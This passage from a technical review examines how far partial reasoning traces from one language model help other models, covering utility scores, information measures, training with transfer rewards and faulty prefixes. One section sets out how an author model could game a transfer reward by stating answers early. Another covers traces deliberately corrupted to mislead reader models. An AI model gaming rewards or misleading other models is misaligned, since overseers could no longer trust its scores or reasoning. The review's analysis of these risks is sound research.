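or 64%. The baseline is 30%, so the mean uplift is 34 points. If the reader model never loses a problem it has already solved, the numbers of first successes are 3, 2, 1, 2 and 2. Their entropy is 1.557, and dividing by log 5, or 1.609, gives a second-order utility of about 0.97.

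The table compares these traces with four other invented sets for the same ten problems.

| Traces | Solved at the five cuts | First-order utility | Mean uplift (points) | Second-order utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help throughout | 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 64% | 34 | 0.97 |
| State the answer first | 9, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 98% | 68 | 0.20 |
| Help only at the end | 3, 3, 3, 3, 10 | 44% | 14 | 0.38 |
| Never help, reader solves the same three each time | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
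| Never help, reader has a 30% chance on every attempt | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 (on average) | 30% | 0 | 0.93 |

Traces that give away the answer get by far the highest first-order utility, even after subtracting the baseline. Their second-order utility is low, as intended. But useless traces can score almost as high on second-order utility as the best traces (last row), because lucky successes also spread out along the trace. A high second-order utility is therefore weak evidence that a trace is useful unless there is also substantial uplift.

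The second-order score also depends heavily on trace length, with a correlation of −0.91 across Roytburg and colleagues' 36 combinations of author model and benchmark. Part of this may be an artefact of where they cut the traces. A reader model that can solve a problem unaided will often be right at the first prefix, which is three sentences long. In traces of 150 sentences or more, that prefix falls in the first 2%, so these successes pile up at one position. In shorter traces it might fall at 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the length, so the successes spread out and the score rises.

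Neither utility is a good substitute for the full curve. If an experimenter needs a single figure, the uplift averaged over prefixes that end before the answer appears is easier to interpret than either, provided the baseline comes from the same questions.

### Usable information

Accuracy records only whether the reader model got the answer right. Information theory offers a finer measure, based on how much a text reduces uncertainty, but its classical form gives the wrong result for reasoning. A mathematics question determines its own answer, so a reader with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty left after reading the question, and even a perfect solution would add no information.

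*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem by measuring uncertainty for a reader with limited computing power. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything the plain text does but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although it adds no information in the classical sense. A chain of thought can help a weaker model similarly. The identity in the 1989 AIME problem follows from ordinary algebra, but a small model may not be able to find it.

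For a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, they define the remaining uncertainty about an answer Y, given a text X, as

H_V(Y | X) = min E[−log f(y | x)]

where f(y | x) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true answer y, and the minimum is over all predictors in V. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the text brings about:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

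Usable information is never negative on average, because its definition requires that the reader can always ignore the text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative for a single example. In a continuation test, even the average can be negative, because a fixed reader model may not ignore an unhelpful prefix.

*Conditional probing* (2021) extended the measure to information beyond a baseline. In a continuation test the baseline is the question, and the gain from one prefix is

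log₂ P(correct | question, prefix) − log₂ P(correct | question)

If the prefix raises the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 40%, the gain is three bits, because the probability has doubled three times.

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to rationales, short written explanations of a model's answer. It aims to give no credit to a rationale that merely restates the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" for the question of where mushrooms stay fresh. The method trains a baseline model to predict the answer from a sentence like this alone, and a second model to predict it from the sentence plus the rationale. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities the two models assign to the answer. On a set of common-sense questions, rationales that only restated the answer scored fairly high on two accuracy-based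 metrics, including the one from Hase and colleagues, and low on REV, as its design ensures.

This is a neat way to deal with leaked answers, but it probably wouldn't work with a capable reader model, which could read the answer from the baseline sentence. That would leave almost no uncertainty for the trace to remove. Chen and colleagues also warn that REV can be positive for a rationale that supports a wrong answer, so it doesn't replace accuracy.

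Later work scored individual steps. *ReCEval* (2023) gives each step separate scores for correctness and informativeness. A step is informative if it adds new information that helps derive the model's answer. The separate correctness score matters because that answer may be wrong.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) uses the correct answer instead. Its information gain for step t is

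E[log P(Y | Xₜ)] − E[log P(Y | Xₜ₋₁)]

where Y is the correct final answer and Xₜ is the model's output at step t. On PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, steps with low gain tended to be the wrong ones. The method needs only final answers, so it avoids the expense of labelling every step.

Some scores don't use the correct answer. *InfoDensity* (2026) measures how much the model's average uncertainty about its next token falls from one step to the next. It treats a fall as a sign of progress, but a model can also become more certain of a wrong answer.

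*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) examines when growing certainty indicates progress. It criticises earlier work, including the information-gain paper, for assuming this link without deriving it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 50%. The next step moves that probability to 90% or 10%, equally often. The model becomes more certain either way, but the average probability of the correct answer is still 50%. The average log-probability falls, because the logarithm falls more from 50% to 10% than it rises from 50% to 90%. Similarly, the average of the author model's own potential over all traces stays constant, so the average of its logarithm can't rise.

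Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues then tested 16 open-weight models on four benchmarks. In base models, falling uncertainty did not reliably mean that the correct answer was becoming more probable. The link generally grew stronger with later training, but it could weaken on tasks too difficult for the model. A score based only on certainty is therefore least trustworthy on hard problems, where an overseer would most want to use it.

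### When to use log-probabilities

Log-probabilities work best for forced answers to multiple-choice questions, or to other questions with short answers in a fixed form. They can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. If a prefix raises the probability of the correct option from 2% to 10%, the reader model will probably still choose another option, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the log score rises by 2.3 bits. This sensitivity is valuable when an experimenter has few questions or wants to compare individual steps. Scoring this way also takes little compute, since a single pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the options.

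For free continuation, accuracy is the better choice, because the probability of an answer immediately after the prefix is not the probability that the model will reach that answer after further reasoning. In one test in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026), the prompt asked for reasoning, but the scoring program read the answer probabilities before the model had written any. The total probability of the answer labels fell about 14-fold, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, because the model was about to start an explanation, although its later layers still contained the answer. The paper recommends reading the probability where the prompt asks for the answer, which for free continuation means after the reasoning has finished.

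Raw accuracy can be averaged even when every attempt from some prefix fails. If an experimenter instead estimated potential by sampling and averaged its logarithm, one such prefix would make the average meaningless, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Even with forced answers, a few extreme cases can dominate a log score. Suppose a prefix doubles the probability of the correct answer on nine questions, gaining one bit each time, but on the tenth it drives that probability close to zero, losing 13 bits. The average is −0.4 bits, although the prefix helped on nine of the ten questions. A negative score may be appropriate if confident errors are especially harmful, but it would mislead someone who only wants to know how often the prefix helps. Reporting the median gain and the change in accuracy alongside the mean would make the difference visible.

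The score can also be wrong when the correct answer can be written in several ways. A reader model may divide its probability among "1/2", "0.5" and "one half", so a program that looks up only one of them will underestimate how likely the model is to be right. As with the formatting problems described earlier, a prefix can then raise the score just by making the expected form more likely.

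## Whether models with better answers write more useful reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues ran the largest published comparison of author models. Reasoning from the two most accurate models helped small reader models less than reasoning from most of the other models did. They conclude that more accurate models tend to write less useful reasoning, but their data only weakly support this as a general rule. Training experiments can test the link more directly because they start from the same model and change only how it learns.

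### Twelve author models

Twelve open models each answered 5,000 questions from MATH, 448 from GPQA and 1,585 from the LSAT, producing 84,396 traces. Two readers that are not reasoning models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, then continued prefixes of the correct traces. The score, first-order transfer utility, is the readers' average accuracy over all the points where the traces were cut. The table averages the published figures for the three benchmarks.

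| Author model | Accuracy (%) | Trace length (tokens) | Transfer utility (%) | Utility rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 1,462 | 43.0 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 2,141 | 43.6 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 4,312 | 61.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 4,767 | 56.9 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68 | 3,099 | 43.3 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 3,747 | 47.8 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 960 | 41.8 | 12 |
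| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 5,716 | 60.3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 3,372 | 48.0 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 696 | 44.0 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 3,783 | 52.5 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 686 | 45.1 | 7 |

GPT-OSS-120B ranks first in accuracy but 11th in transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B ranks eighth in accuracy and second in transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues write that traces from the highest-performing models rank lowest. That fits the two GPT-OSS models, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which are third and fourth in accuracy, rank first and third in transfer utility. Also, only 2.2 points separate eighth place from twelfth in transfer utility.

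The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. This figure pools 36 data points, one for each model on each benchmark, so it partly reflects differences between the benchmarks. Average accuracy is higher on MATH (83%) than on GPQA (50%), but average transfer utility is lower on MATH (45%) than on GPQA (55%), where a reader model can guess among four options. Pooling benchmarks like these gives a negative correlation even if accuracy and utility are unrelated within each one. When the correlation is calculated for each benchmark from the published figures, it is about −0.25 on MATH, −0.14 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. The overall ranks in the table give a correlation of −0.17.

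The 95% confidence interval for the pooled figure, −0.42 to −0.36, looks precise because the researchers resampled traces and kept the same 12 models. It indicates how much the correlation would vary with other traces from these models, but not with other models. With only 12 models, a rank correlation has to be beyond about ±0.59 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The sign also depends on one developer's models, since removing the two GPT-OSS models changes the −0.17 to +0.27.

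Leaving out prefixes that already contain the answer makes the paper's claim look somewhat stronger. Kimi-K2-Thinking then drops to sixth overall, and the two GPT-OSS models rank in the bottom two. The correlation with accuracy becomes −0.37, though it is still +0.09 without the GPT-OSS models. DeepSeek-R1 moves up to second, so a fairly accurate model can write useful traces even by this measure.

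Some of the accuracy figures may also be misleading. The experimenters allowed 8,192 tokens for the reasoning and the final response together. On GPQA, OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens of reasoning and scored 29%, so it probably reached the limit on many questions. A token limit lowers the accuracy of models that write at length, which also have high transfer utility, so it would push the correlation down. Leaving out OpenReasoning-32B changes the GPQA correlation from −0.14 to about +0.12. Other scores are odd for less obvious reasons. QwQ-32B scored 40% on MATH, where every other model scored at least 79%, yet it came fifth on the LSAT. Qwen3-8B scored 31% on the LSAT, half the score of the smaller Qwen3-4B.

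The comparison by Aggarwal and colleagues doesn't show a simple link either. Two of their four author models, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi4-Reasoning, were trained specifically for reasoning. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, complete traces from DeepSeek-R1 corrected 70.4% of the reader models' mistakes, the most of any author model, while those from Phi4-Reasoning corrected the fewest, at 53.8%.

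### Longer traces score higher

Trace length predicts transfer utility much better than accuracy does. The six models with the longest traces have the six highest transfer utilities, and the correlation across the 36 data points is +0.68. The pattern disappears among the other six models, where the two Gemma models rank highest, at seventh and eighth overall, even though they write the shortest traces.

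Part of the effect could come from cutting traces at equal shares of their length. On MATH, the first tenth of an average trace is about 450 tokens for OpenReasoning-32B and about 60 for GPT-OSS-120B, so the score compares what reader models do with prefixes that differ more than sevenfold in length. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with cuts at every 4% of a trace's tokens instead of at sentence boundaries, and the new rankings agreed fairly well with the old ones (correlations of 0.78 and 0.80 for the two reader models). This addresses differences in sentence length, but the prefixes still differ in size because 4% of a long trace is more text than 4% of a short one.

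Adjusting for length barely changes the correlation between accuracy and utility, which moves from −0.39 to −0.37, so less accurate models did not score well only because they wrote more. Accuracy and length are only weakly correlated in these data (−0.19). The adjusted figure still pools the three benchmarks, however, so it has the same problem as the original.

The adjustment can't show why longer traces help. They may include steps that other models skip, or they may repeat a point until the reader model uses it. Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces have the highest utility on MATH, but 27% of their sentences closely resemble an earlier sentence in the same trace, compared with 4.7% for GPT-OSS-120B, so it is hard to tell which explanation applies.

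A better test would give reader models the first 500 tokens of every trace, to show which model's text is most useful for a given amount of reading. Another would have one author model write a short and a long version of the same solution. This would keep the author model's ability fixed, so any difference in uplift would come from how it wrote the solution.

The usefulness of a model's traces seems to be a fairly stable trait. Model rankings by transfer utility agree across benchmarks at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.48 for rankings by accuracy. But rankings by trace length agree at 0.86, so the stable trait may mostly be how much a model tends to write.

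### Scoring only correct traces

The main scores cover only traces that end in the correct answer. As discussed in the previous section, the paper gives two incompatible descriptions of how the questions were chosen, and each affects the comparison with accuracy differently.

The scores may cover only the 1,761 questions that all 12 models solved, a quarter of the total. Every author model would then be compared on the same questions, but these are probably easy, and they exclude every question on which the models differ in accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B might write fuller traces on the hard questions that only it can solve, and the scores would not include those traces.

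Alternatively, each model's score may cover all the questions it solved. A more accurate model's score then includes harder questions, which can lower it however well the model writes, as in the previous section's example of a benchmark with an easy and a hard half. On GPQA, GPT-OSS-120B solved about 314 questions and OpenReasoning-32B about 130. This difference in questions alone could produce a negative correlation between accuracy and utility.

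The study compares only correct traces, so it can't show whether useful traces are more often correct. Suppose one model solves 80% of questions and writes tersely, while another solves 50% and explains everything. The second could have the higher transfer utility. Yet for each model, the traces that help a reader model most might still be the most likely to end correctly. To test this, an experimenter would have to sample several traces per question from one author model, score the incorrect ones too, and check whether the more useful prefixes more often led that author model to the right answer.

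### What reward models pick up

Developers sometimes train language models with reward models, which score responses by their predicted quality. If these scores rose with transfer utility, this training would already encourage useful traces. Roytburg and colleagues tested two reward models that give a whole trace one score and a third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, that scores each step. The table shows how each model's scores correlate with first-order transfer utility.

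| Reward model | All traces | Questions all 12 models solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.26 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | +0.02 | −0.05 |

On the commonly solved questions, the correlations are close to zero. They are also close to zero for individual traces, ranging from −0.09 to +0.02. The negative values for the first two reward models across all traces seem to come mainly from differences in accuracy, since they nearly vanish when every trace is correct.

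These reward models' scores therefore barely depend on whether a correct trace would help a weaker model. This isn't very surprising, because two of the models learned from preferences between pairs of responses. The third learned to judge mathematical steps, but here it also scored traces for science questions and law-school puzzles.

### The same model trained in two ways

Finished models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of accuracy. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) started from three small base models and trained each in two ways on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. One method was reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final answer, and the other was supervised fine-tuning to imitate worked solutions. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

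Three other small models then read partial traces, cut off at each tenth of their length, and guessed the final answer. Sullivan and Koller withheld the question so that the models couldn't solve it themselves, and counted a guess as successful if it matched the author model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

| Base model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning (%) | Accuracy, imitation (%) | Traces that readers followed better |
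|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23 | 32 | Imitation |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12 | 24 | Imitation |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79 | 63 | About equal |

For Llama and Gemma, the more accurate version also wrote traces that were easier to follow, but accuracy doesn't seem to be the reason. When Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, by taking one from an earlier point in its training, the version trained by imitation still wrote traces that were easier to follow. For Qwen, reinforcement learning raised accuracy well above that of the imitation version without making the traces harder to follow. The training method therefore appears to matter more here than accuracy.

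Sullivan and Koller think reinforcement learning changes a model's language mainly when the task is new to it. The base Qwen model could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to learn the task itself. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to confirm it. The imitation models also had an advantage because they copied the style of human-written solutions that the reader models may well have seen in training. Because most of the Llama and Gemma answers were wrong, the experiment measures how predictable an answer is from the trace, which is different from uplift.

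The paper also proves that limiting a model's drift from human language limits the reward it can reach. The proof measures drift over the reasoning and the answer together, so a model could earn the extra reward by changing only its answers. The proof therefore doesn't show that keeping traces useful must lower accuracy, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does in practice.

### Rewarding a model when another model succeeds

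*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) turned the continuation test into a training method. Its main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the author model on 3,000 of the harder MATH problems, with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the reader model.

1. The author model writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. The program cuts each solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length.
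3. The reader model, whose weights stay fixed, continues each prefix once and gives an answer.
4. Each solution earns a reward based on both models' answers.
5. The training algorithm makes solutions with above-average rewards for that problem more likely and the others less likely.

The reward for one solution is

R = aA + F + tT

where A is 1 if the author model's own answer is correct and 0 otherwise, T is the same for the reader model's answer, and F rewards the required format. In the main experiment a = 0.1 and t = 1, so the reader model's success counts ten times as much as the author model's.

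The next table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which omits T. Accuracy is the average over 64 attempts at each question. The majority vote takes the most common of the 64 answers, so it rises when a model reaches the same correct answer consistently. AMC23 is another mathematics contest. The last row is from a separate experiment that used Llama models as both author and reader.

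| Benchmark | Accuracy: before / ordinary / transfer (%) | Majority vote: before / ordinary / transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 / 76.2 / 77.0 | 82.6 / 82.2 / 84.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.1 / 89.4 / 92.0 | 93.3 / 92.9 / 94.2 |
| AMC23 | 46.2 / 52.8 / 53.5 | 60.8 / 61.7 / 67.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 / 11.6 / 14.8 | 16.7 / 18.9 / 21.1 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 / 50.0 / 45.0 | 60.8 / 59.8 / 63.4 |

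For Qwen, rewarding transfer didn't reduce accuracy on any of these benchmarks, and it improved the majority vote on all of them. Most of the accuracy gains are small. On MATH-500 the gain is 0.8 points, or 0.2 using the 76.8% that the paper gives elsewhere for ordinary training. The abstract gives a gain of 3.6 points for the majority vote with 64 answers, but the results show 2.0 points with 64 answers and 3.6 with 16. The contests have only 40 and 30 questions, and the paper reports repeated evaluations but no repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

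Llama-3.1-8B lost five points of accuracy compared with ordinary training, although its majority vote improved. The choice of reader model also mattered. When Lee and colleagues trained the Qwen author model with Llama-3.2-3B as its reader, accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.0%, lower than with ordinary training, and the majority vote was no better. The clear benefits came when both models were Qwen, so it is less certain that the method teaches reasoning any model can use.

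Models do seem to learn faster with this method. It reached 76.2% on MATH-500 after 40 training steps, while ordinary training took 100 steps to do so, and running the reader model added only about 7% to the computation per step. More useful reasoning is one possible explanation. Another is that the reader model supplies more feedback. If all eight solutions to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, ordinary training gets no signal from the answers, because no solution did better than the average. The reader model's successes and failures still differ between solutions, so they provide a signal. Having the author model continue its own prefixes would help separate these explanations, since this would add feedback without a second model.

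Lee and colleagues also measured whether the traces became more useful. Qwen2.5-3B answered more accurately when continuing prefixes from their model than when continuing those from the ordinarily trained model, at every cut from 10% to 90%. But Qwen2.5-3B was also the reader model during training, so the author model may have learned what suits that reader. A reader model that wasn't used in training would be a much better test. Lee and colleagues didn't measure the length of the traces, how early they state the answer, whether people find them easier to follow, or whether they are faithful.

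### How a model could game the reward

The easiest way to help another model answer correctly is to tell it the answer. With random cuts between 30% and 90%, the chance that a prefix includes an answer first stated at position p is

(0.9 − p) / 0.6

for p between 0.3 and 0.9. In Roytburg and colleagues' MATH traces, the median position of the first detected answer was about 87%, which gives a chance of 5%. An answer stated in the first 30% would always be in the prefix.

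If the reader model succeeds 60% of the time without the answer and always copies the answer when it sees it, moving the answer from 87% to 30% of the way through the trace raises the expected transfer reward from 0.62 to 1 without improving the reasoning. On hard problems, an early guess would often be wrong and mislead the reader model, so the incentive to answer early is strongest on problems that the author model can solve with little written reasoning. The ordinary answer reward doesn't discourage answering early, since the final answer is correct either way.

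There is no direct evidence that Lee and colleagues' model stated its answers earlier. The one trace they print from it derives the result in order and gives the answer at the end. But they found that the model's advantage over ordinary training was larger when the reasoning was cut off early. They take this as a sign that its openings were more informative, though earlier answers would produce the same pattern.

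*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) rewards a teacher model for explanations that raise the probability a student model assigns to the known solution. The paper notes that the teacher could earn this reward by repeating the solution, so it adds a second reward term that favours explanations whose steps the student can follow from the question and its existing knowledge alone.

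*CORE* (2026) has models learn from one another. When one model has solved a problem, another that has not can try it with the first model's reasoning as a hint, and there is a bonus if it succeeds. To prevent copying, the method removes explicit markers such as "Final answer:" and \boxed{} from the hint. This would miss an answer that appears in the working itself, such as "784 + 84 + 1 = 869" in the worked example with the identity.

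*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains a tutor model through conversations with a student, has the strictest rule. A judge model rejects a conversation if the tutor states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has made an attempt, or lays out the whole solution so that only arithmetic is left. It does so even if the tutor phrases the hint as a question. This suits tutoring, where the student should find the method independently, but it would be too strict for a continuation test, because naming the right method early is one of the main ways a prefix legitimately helps.

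Early answers can also make traces worse as training material. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), student models learned from traces written either with or without seeing the correct answer in advance. The students then solved MATH-500 problems without seeing the answers. Students trained on the answer-informed traces stated the correct answer within the first fifth of their reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the others. On problems where both kinds of student gave a readable answer, the answer-informed group scored 9.5 points lower with Qwen3-8B and 21.1 points lower with Qwen3-4B. Their training traces were also shorter, so the position of the answer may not be the only cause. Still, a trace that states its answer early would do very well in a continuation test, even though these students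 did worse after learning from such traces.

A safer transfer reward would use only prefixes that end before the answer first appears. The reader-only baseline cancels out when the algorithm compares each of a problem's eight solutions with their average, but it is still needed to evaluate the trained model. That evaluation should also compare where the answer first appears in solutions written before and after training, since a shift towards the start would be the clearest sign that the model had learned to game the reward.

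## What happens when the partial reasoning is wrong

Many of the experiments so far gave reader models traces that ended in the correct answer. When the reasoning contains a mistake, the reader model's answer often doesn't reveal it. In the worked example, suppose the prefix contains the slip 28² = 748. A capable reader model may redo the multiplication and answer 869, which hides the error. Another may accept the figure and answer 748 + 84 + 1 = 833. An experimenter who sees only that answer can't tell whether the mistake came from the prefix or from the reader model's own arithmetic.

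### Rescue and anchoring

Ballon and colleagues measured both outcomes in eleven pairs of models, usually with the stronger model as the reader. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length and forced the author model to answer at each cut. Whenever that answer was wrong, they gave the same prefix to the reader model, which either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning. They report two rates:

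rescue rate = P(reader model is correct | author model is wrong at this cut)

anchoring rate = P(reader model repeats the wrong answer | author model is wrong at this cut)

The two rates need not add up to 100%, because the reader model can also choose a different wrong option. The table gives the range across pairs of models, in per cent.

| Benchmark and mode | Rescue, 20% cut | Rescue, 80% cut | Anchoring, 20% cut | Anchoring, 80% cut |
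|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, forced answer | 20.8–34.1 | 16.4–24.6 | 27.5–50.7 | 50.2–66.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, free continuation | 42.9–68.1 | 25.5–50.3 | 15.3–33.2 | 30.1–56.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, forced answer | 13.9–29.5 | 9.2–23.9 | 28.3–42.2 | 56.6–74.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, free continuation | 46.4–69.4 | 21.2–45.4 | 14.2–23.9 | 40.2–60.3 |

A reader model that guessed at random among the four GPQA options would rescue 25% of the questions and repeat the author model's wrong answer on another 25%. When the reader model has to answer immediately, its rescue rate is close to chance at the first cut and below chance at the last. By the last cut, it usually repeats the author model's wrong answer, so anchoring is well above chance.

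Free continuation helped every pair, but much of the gain may come from letting the second model reason, whatever the prefix. With prefixes from Qwen3-4B on GPQA, gpt-oss-120b's rescue rate rose from 25.5% to 62.2%, averaged over the four cuts. Reasoning without a prefix raises the same model's accuracy on the whole benchmark from 42.3% to 73.1%, a gain nearly as large.

These figures are also weaker evidence about wrong reasoning than the word "rescue" suggests, because the experiment selects prefixes by the author model's answer, not by whether any step is false. Qwen3-14B answers 38.4% of GPQA questions correctly with no reasoning and 62.5% after its full trace. Many of the prefixes that lead it to a wrong answer at the 20% cut must come from traces that later end correctly, and some of these prefixes are probably just unfinished and contain no error.

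At the 80% cut, a wrong answer is more likely to reflect a real mistake than at earlier cuts. The questions are probably harder too, since the author model still gets them wrong after most of its reasoning. Both changes would lower the rescue rate even if long prefixes were no harder to recover from than short ones. Following only the questions that the author model gets wrong at all four cuts would separate the effect of prefix length from these changes.

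### What the reader model would have done alone

A rescue rate of 60% means the prefixes helped if the reader model would have solved 40% of those questions without them, but hurt if it would have solved 75%. This baseline has to be measured on the questions the author model missed, since these are probably harder than average. Ballon and colleagues report unaided accuracy only for all questions together, but their figures still give an upper bound on how much the prefixes helped.

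Consider Qwen3-4B as the author model and gpt-oss-120b as the reader model on MMLU-Pro. Across the four cuts, Qwen3-4B was wrong 46.6% of the time and right 53.4% of the time. After its own full reasoning, gpt-oss-120b answers 79.4% of all questions correctly. Even if it solved every question in the 53.4%, it must also have solved at least

(79.4 − 53.4) / 46.6 = 55.8%

of the ones that Qwen3-4B missed. The rescue rate with free continuation was 57.6%, so the prefixes raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points. If gpt-oss-120b solves 95% of the other questions, which seems more realistic, its unaided accuracy on the missed ones would be 61.5%, and the prefixes lowered it by about four points.

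On GPQA, the same calculation allows for a gain of up to nine points. The paper concludes that incorrect traces contain a signal that stronger models can recover. But the results fit at least as well with a strong reader model solving the question despite the prefix.

Measuring anchoring also requires a baseline, because two models may independently choose the same tempting wrong option. An experimenter should check how often the reader model picks that option without a prefix.

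### Traces corrupted on purpose

Aggarwal and colleagues tested their seven reader models on reasoning that was deliberately wrong. They told each of their four author models to rewrite its own correct trace with one subtle but fatal error, keeping the length and tone and leaving out the final answer. Having the same model do the rewriting keeps the style constant. Their measure, deceptiveness, is the share of a reader model's correct answers that become wrong when it is given the corrupted trace.

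Deceptiveness averaged 49.2% on GSM8K, 40.4% on SVAMP, 29.9% on CommonsenseQA and 27.9% on ARC-Challenge. The GSM8K average weights every pair of models equally, although three of the reader models had answered only 40 to 55 questions correctly on their own. Weighting each question equally lowers the average to about 41%.

Deceptiveness depended more on the author model than on the reader model. On GSM8K, it ranged from 15% with DeepSeek-R1's traces to 77% with Phi4-Reasoning's, compared with 27% to 63% across the reader models. The ranking of author models by how much they misled was also fairly consistent across reader models (an average rank correlation of 0.60), while the ranking of reader models by how easily they were misled varied much more across author models (0.26). Larger reader models were not always harder to mislead, since Phi4-14B was the most resistant on all four benchmarks,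 ahead of the much larger Llama3.1-70B.

DeepSeek-R1's figure is low because it often declined to corrupt its trace and returned a correct one. Its score therefore measures willingness to follow the instruction more than skill at misleading. Even though many of its traces were correct, reader models lost 15% of their correct answers on GSM8K and 11% on ARC-Challenge. Some of those losses may have come from the traces that DeepSeek-R1 did corrupt, but others may have come from the change of prompt, or from questions that the reader model had first got right by luck. The experiment seems to lack a control that gives the reader models the original traces on the same questions, which would show how many correct answers they lose without sabotage.

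Some of the corrupted traces were also too incoherent to serve as examples of flawed reasoning. Two people and an AI model judged 1,000 of them, counting a trace as coherent if it was a recognisable attempt at the question, however mistaken. All three agreed on 925 traces, and they judged 227 of these (24.5%) incoherent, meaning unreadable, unrelated to the question or gibberish. A reader model that fails after such a trace has been confused by it rather than following a bad argument. The paper doesn't break these counts down by author model, so incoherence could account for part of the difference between author models.

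### Noticing a problem and recovering from it

A model may be able to recognise a bad prefix and still follow it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested the two abilities separately with DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used four kinds of unhelpful text, which they illustrate with a problem about a polynomial whose value at 8 is 3/56:

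- Uninformative text is rambling that could precede any answer.
- Irrelevant text solves an unrelated question, for example about photosynthesis.
- Misdirecting text solves a slightly different question, such as the value of a similar polynomial at 6.
- Incorrect text addresses the right question but makes mistakes and ends in a wrong answer, here 1/9.

When asked directly, most models recognised the first three kinds as unhelpful, and larger models did so more reliably. The models were poor at recognising incorrect text, and did worse at this than at solving the same questions from scratch.

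Yang and colleagues then placed the same texts at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it continue. Every kind of text lowered accuracy compared with running the model without it, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Irrelevant passages cut to a tenth of their length hurt larger models more than smaller ones, although the larger models were better at recognising them. The smallest model's accuracy after such a passage was 1.3 times that of the largest. Two other model families showed the same tendency.

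The researchers read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant passage. In 28 of them, the model continued with the irrelevant topic. In 29, it paused at least once to re-examine its work, but only checked details within the wrong line of reasoning. A "wait" in the continuation is therefore poor evidence that a reader model has checked the prefix against the question.

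Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text helped most when that text was incorrect or was full-length misdirecting text. Even then, accuracy with these two kinds of text was at most about half of what it was with no inserted text.

Li and Goyal similarly found that a model can solve problems well but recover poorly from distraction. They interrupted a model's correct reasoning at points from the start to 80% of the way through, inserting the first fifth of its reasoning on a different question. On mathematics questions that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models' average accuracy after the interruption was 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest unaided accuracy on the full mathematics benchmarks, at 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, with an unaided accuracy of 59.9%, recovered 98.4% of the time.

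Recovery seems to depend partly on how developers trained the model. In further experiments, student models trained on another model's traces inherited that model's poor recovery, even when all the traces were correct. Reinforcement learning improved recovery after imitation training had stopped helping.

A reader model's unaided accuracy is a poor predictor of how it will respond to a faulty prefix. An experimenter can measure that response beforehand by inserting irrelevant text into problems the model reliably solves. The results do not transfer directly to subtle errors, because a passage about another question is much easier to spot than a wrong sign in an otherwise correct derivation.

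### Agreement on wrong answers

Without an answer key, it is risky to treat agreement between reader models as a sign that the reasoning is sound. As described earlier, Pal and colleagues raised five models' agreement on medical calculations from 25% to as much as 66% by giving them the same trace. In that comparison, no set of traces gave the five models an average accuracy above 40%. Two models can't both be right more often than their average accuracy, so at least 26 of those 66 percentage points must be agreement on the same wrong answer.

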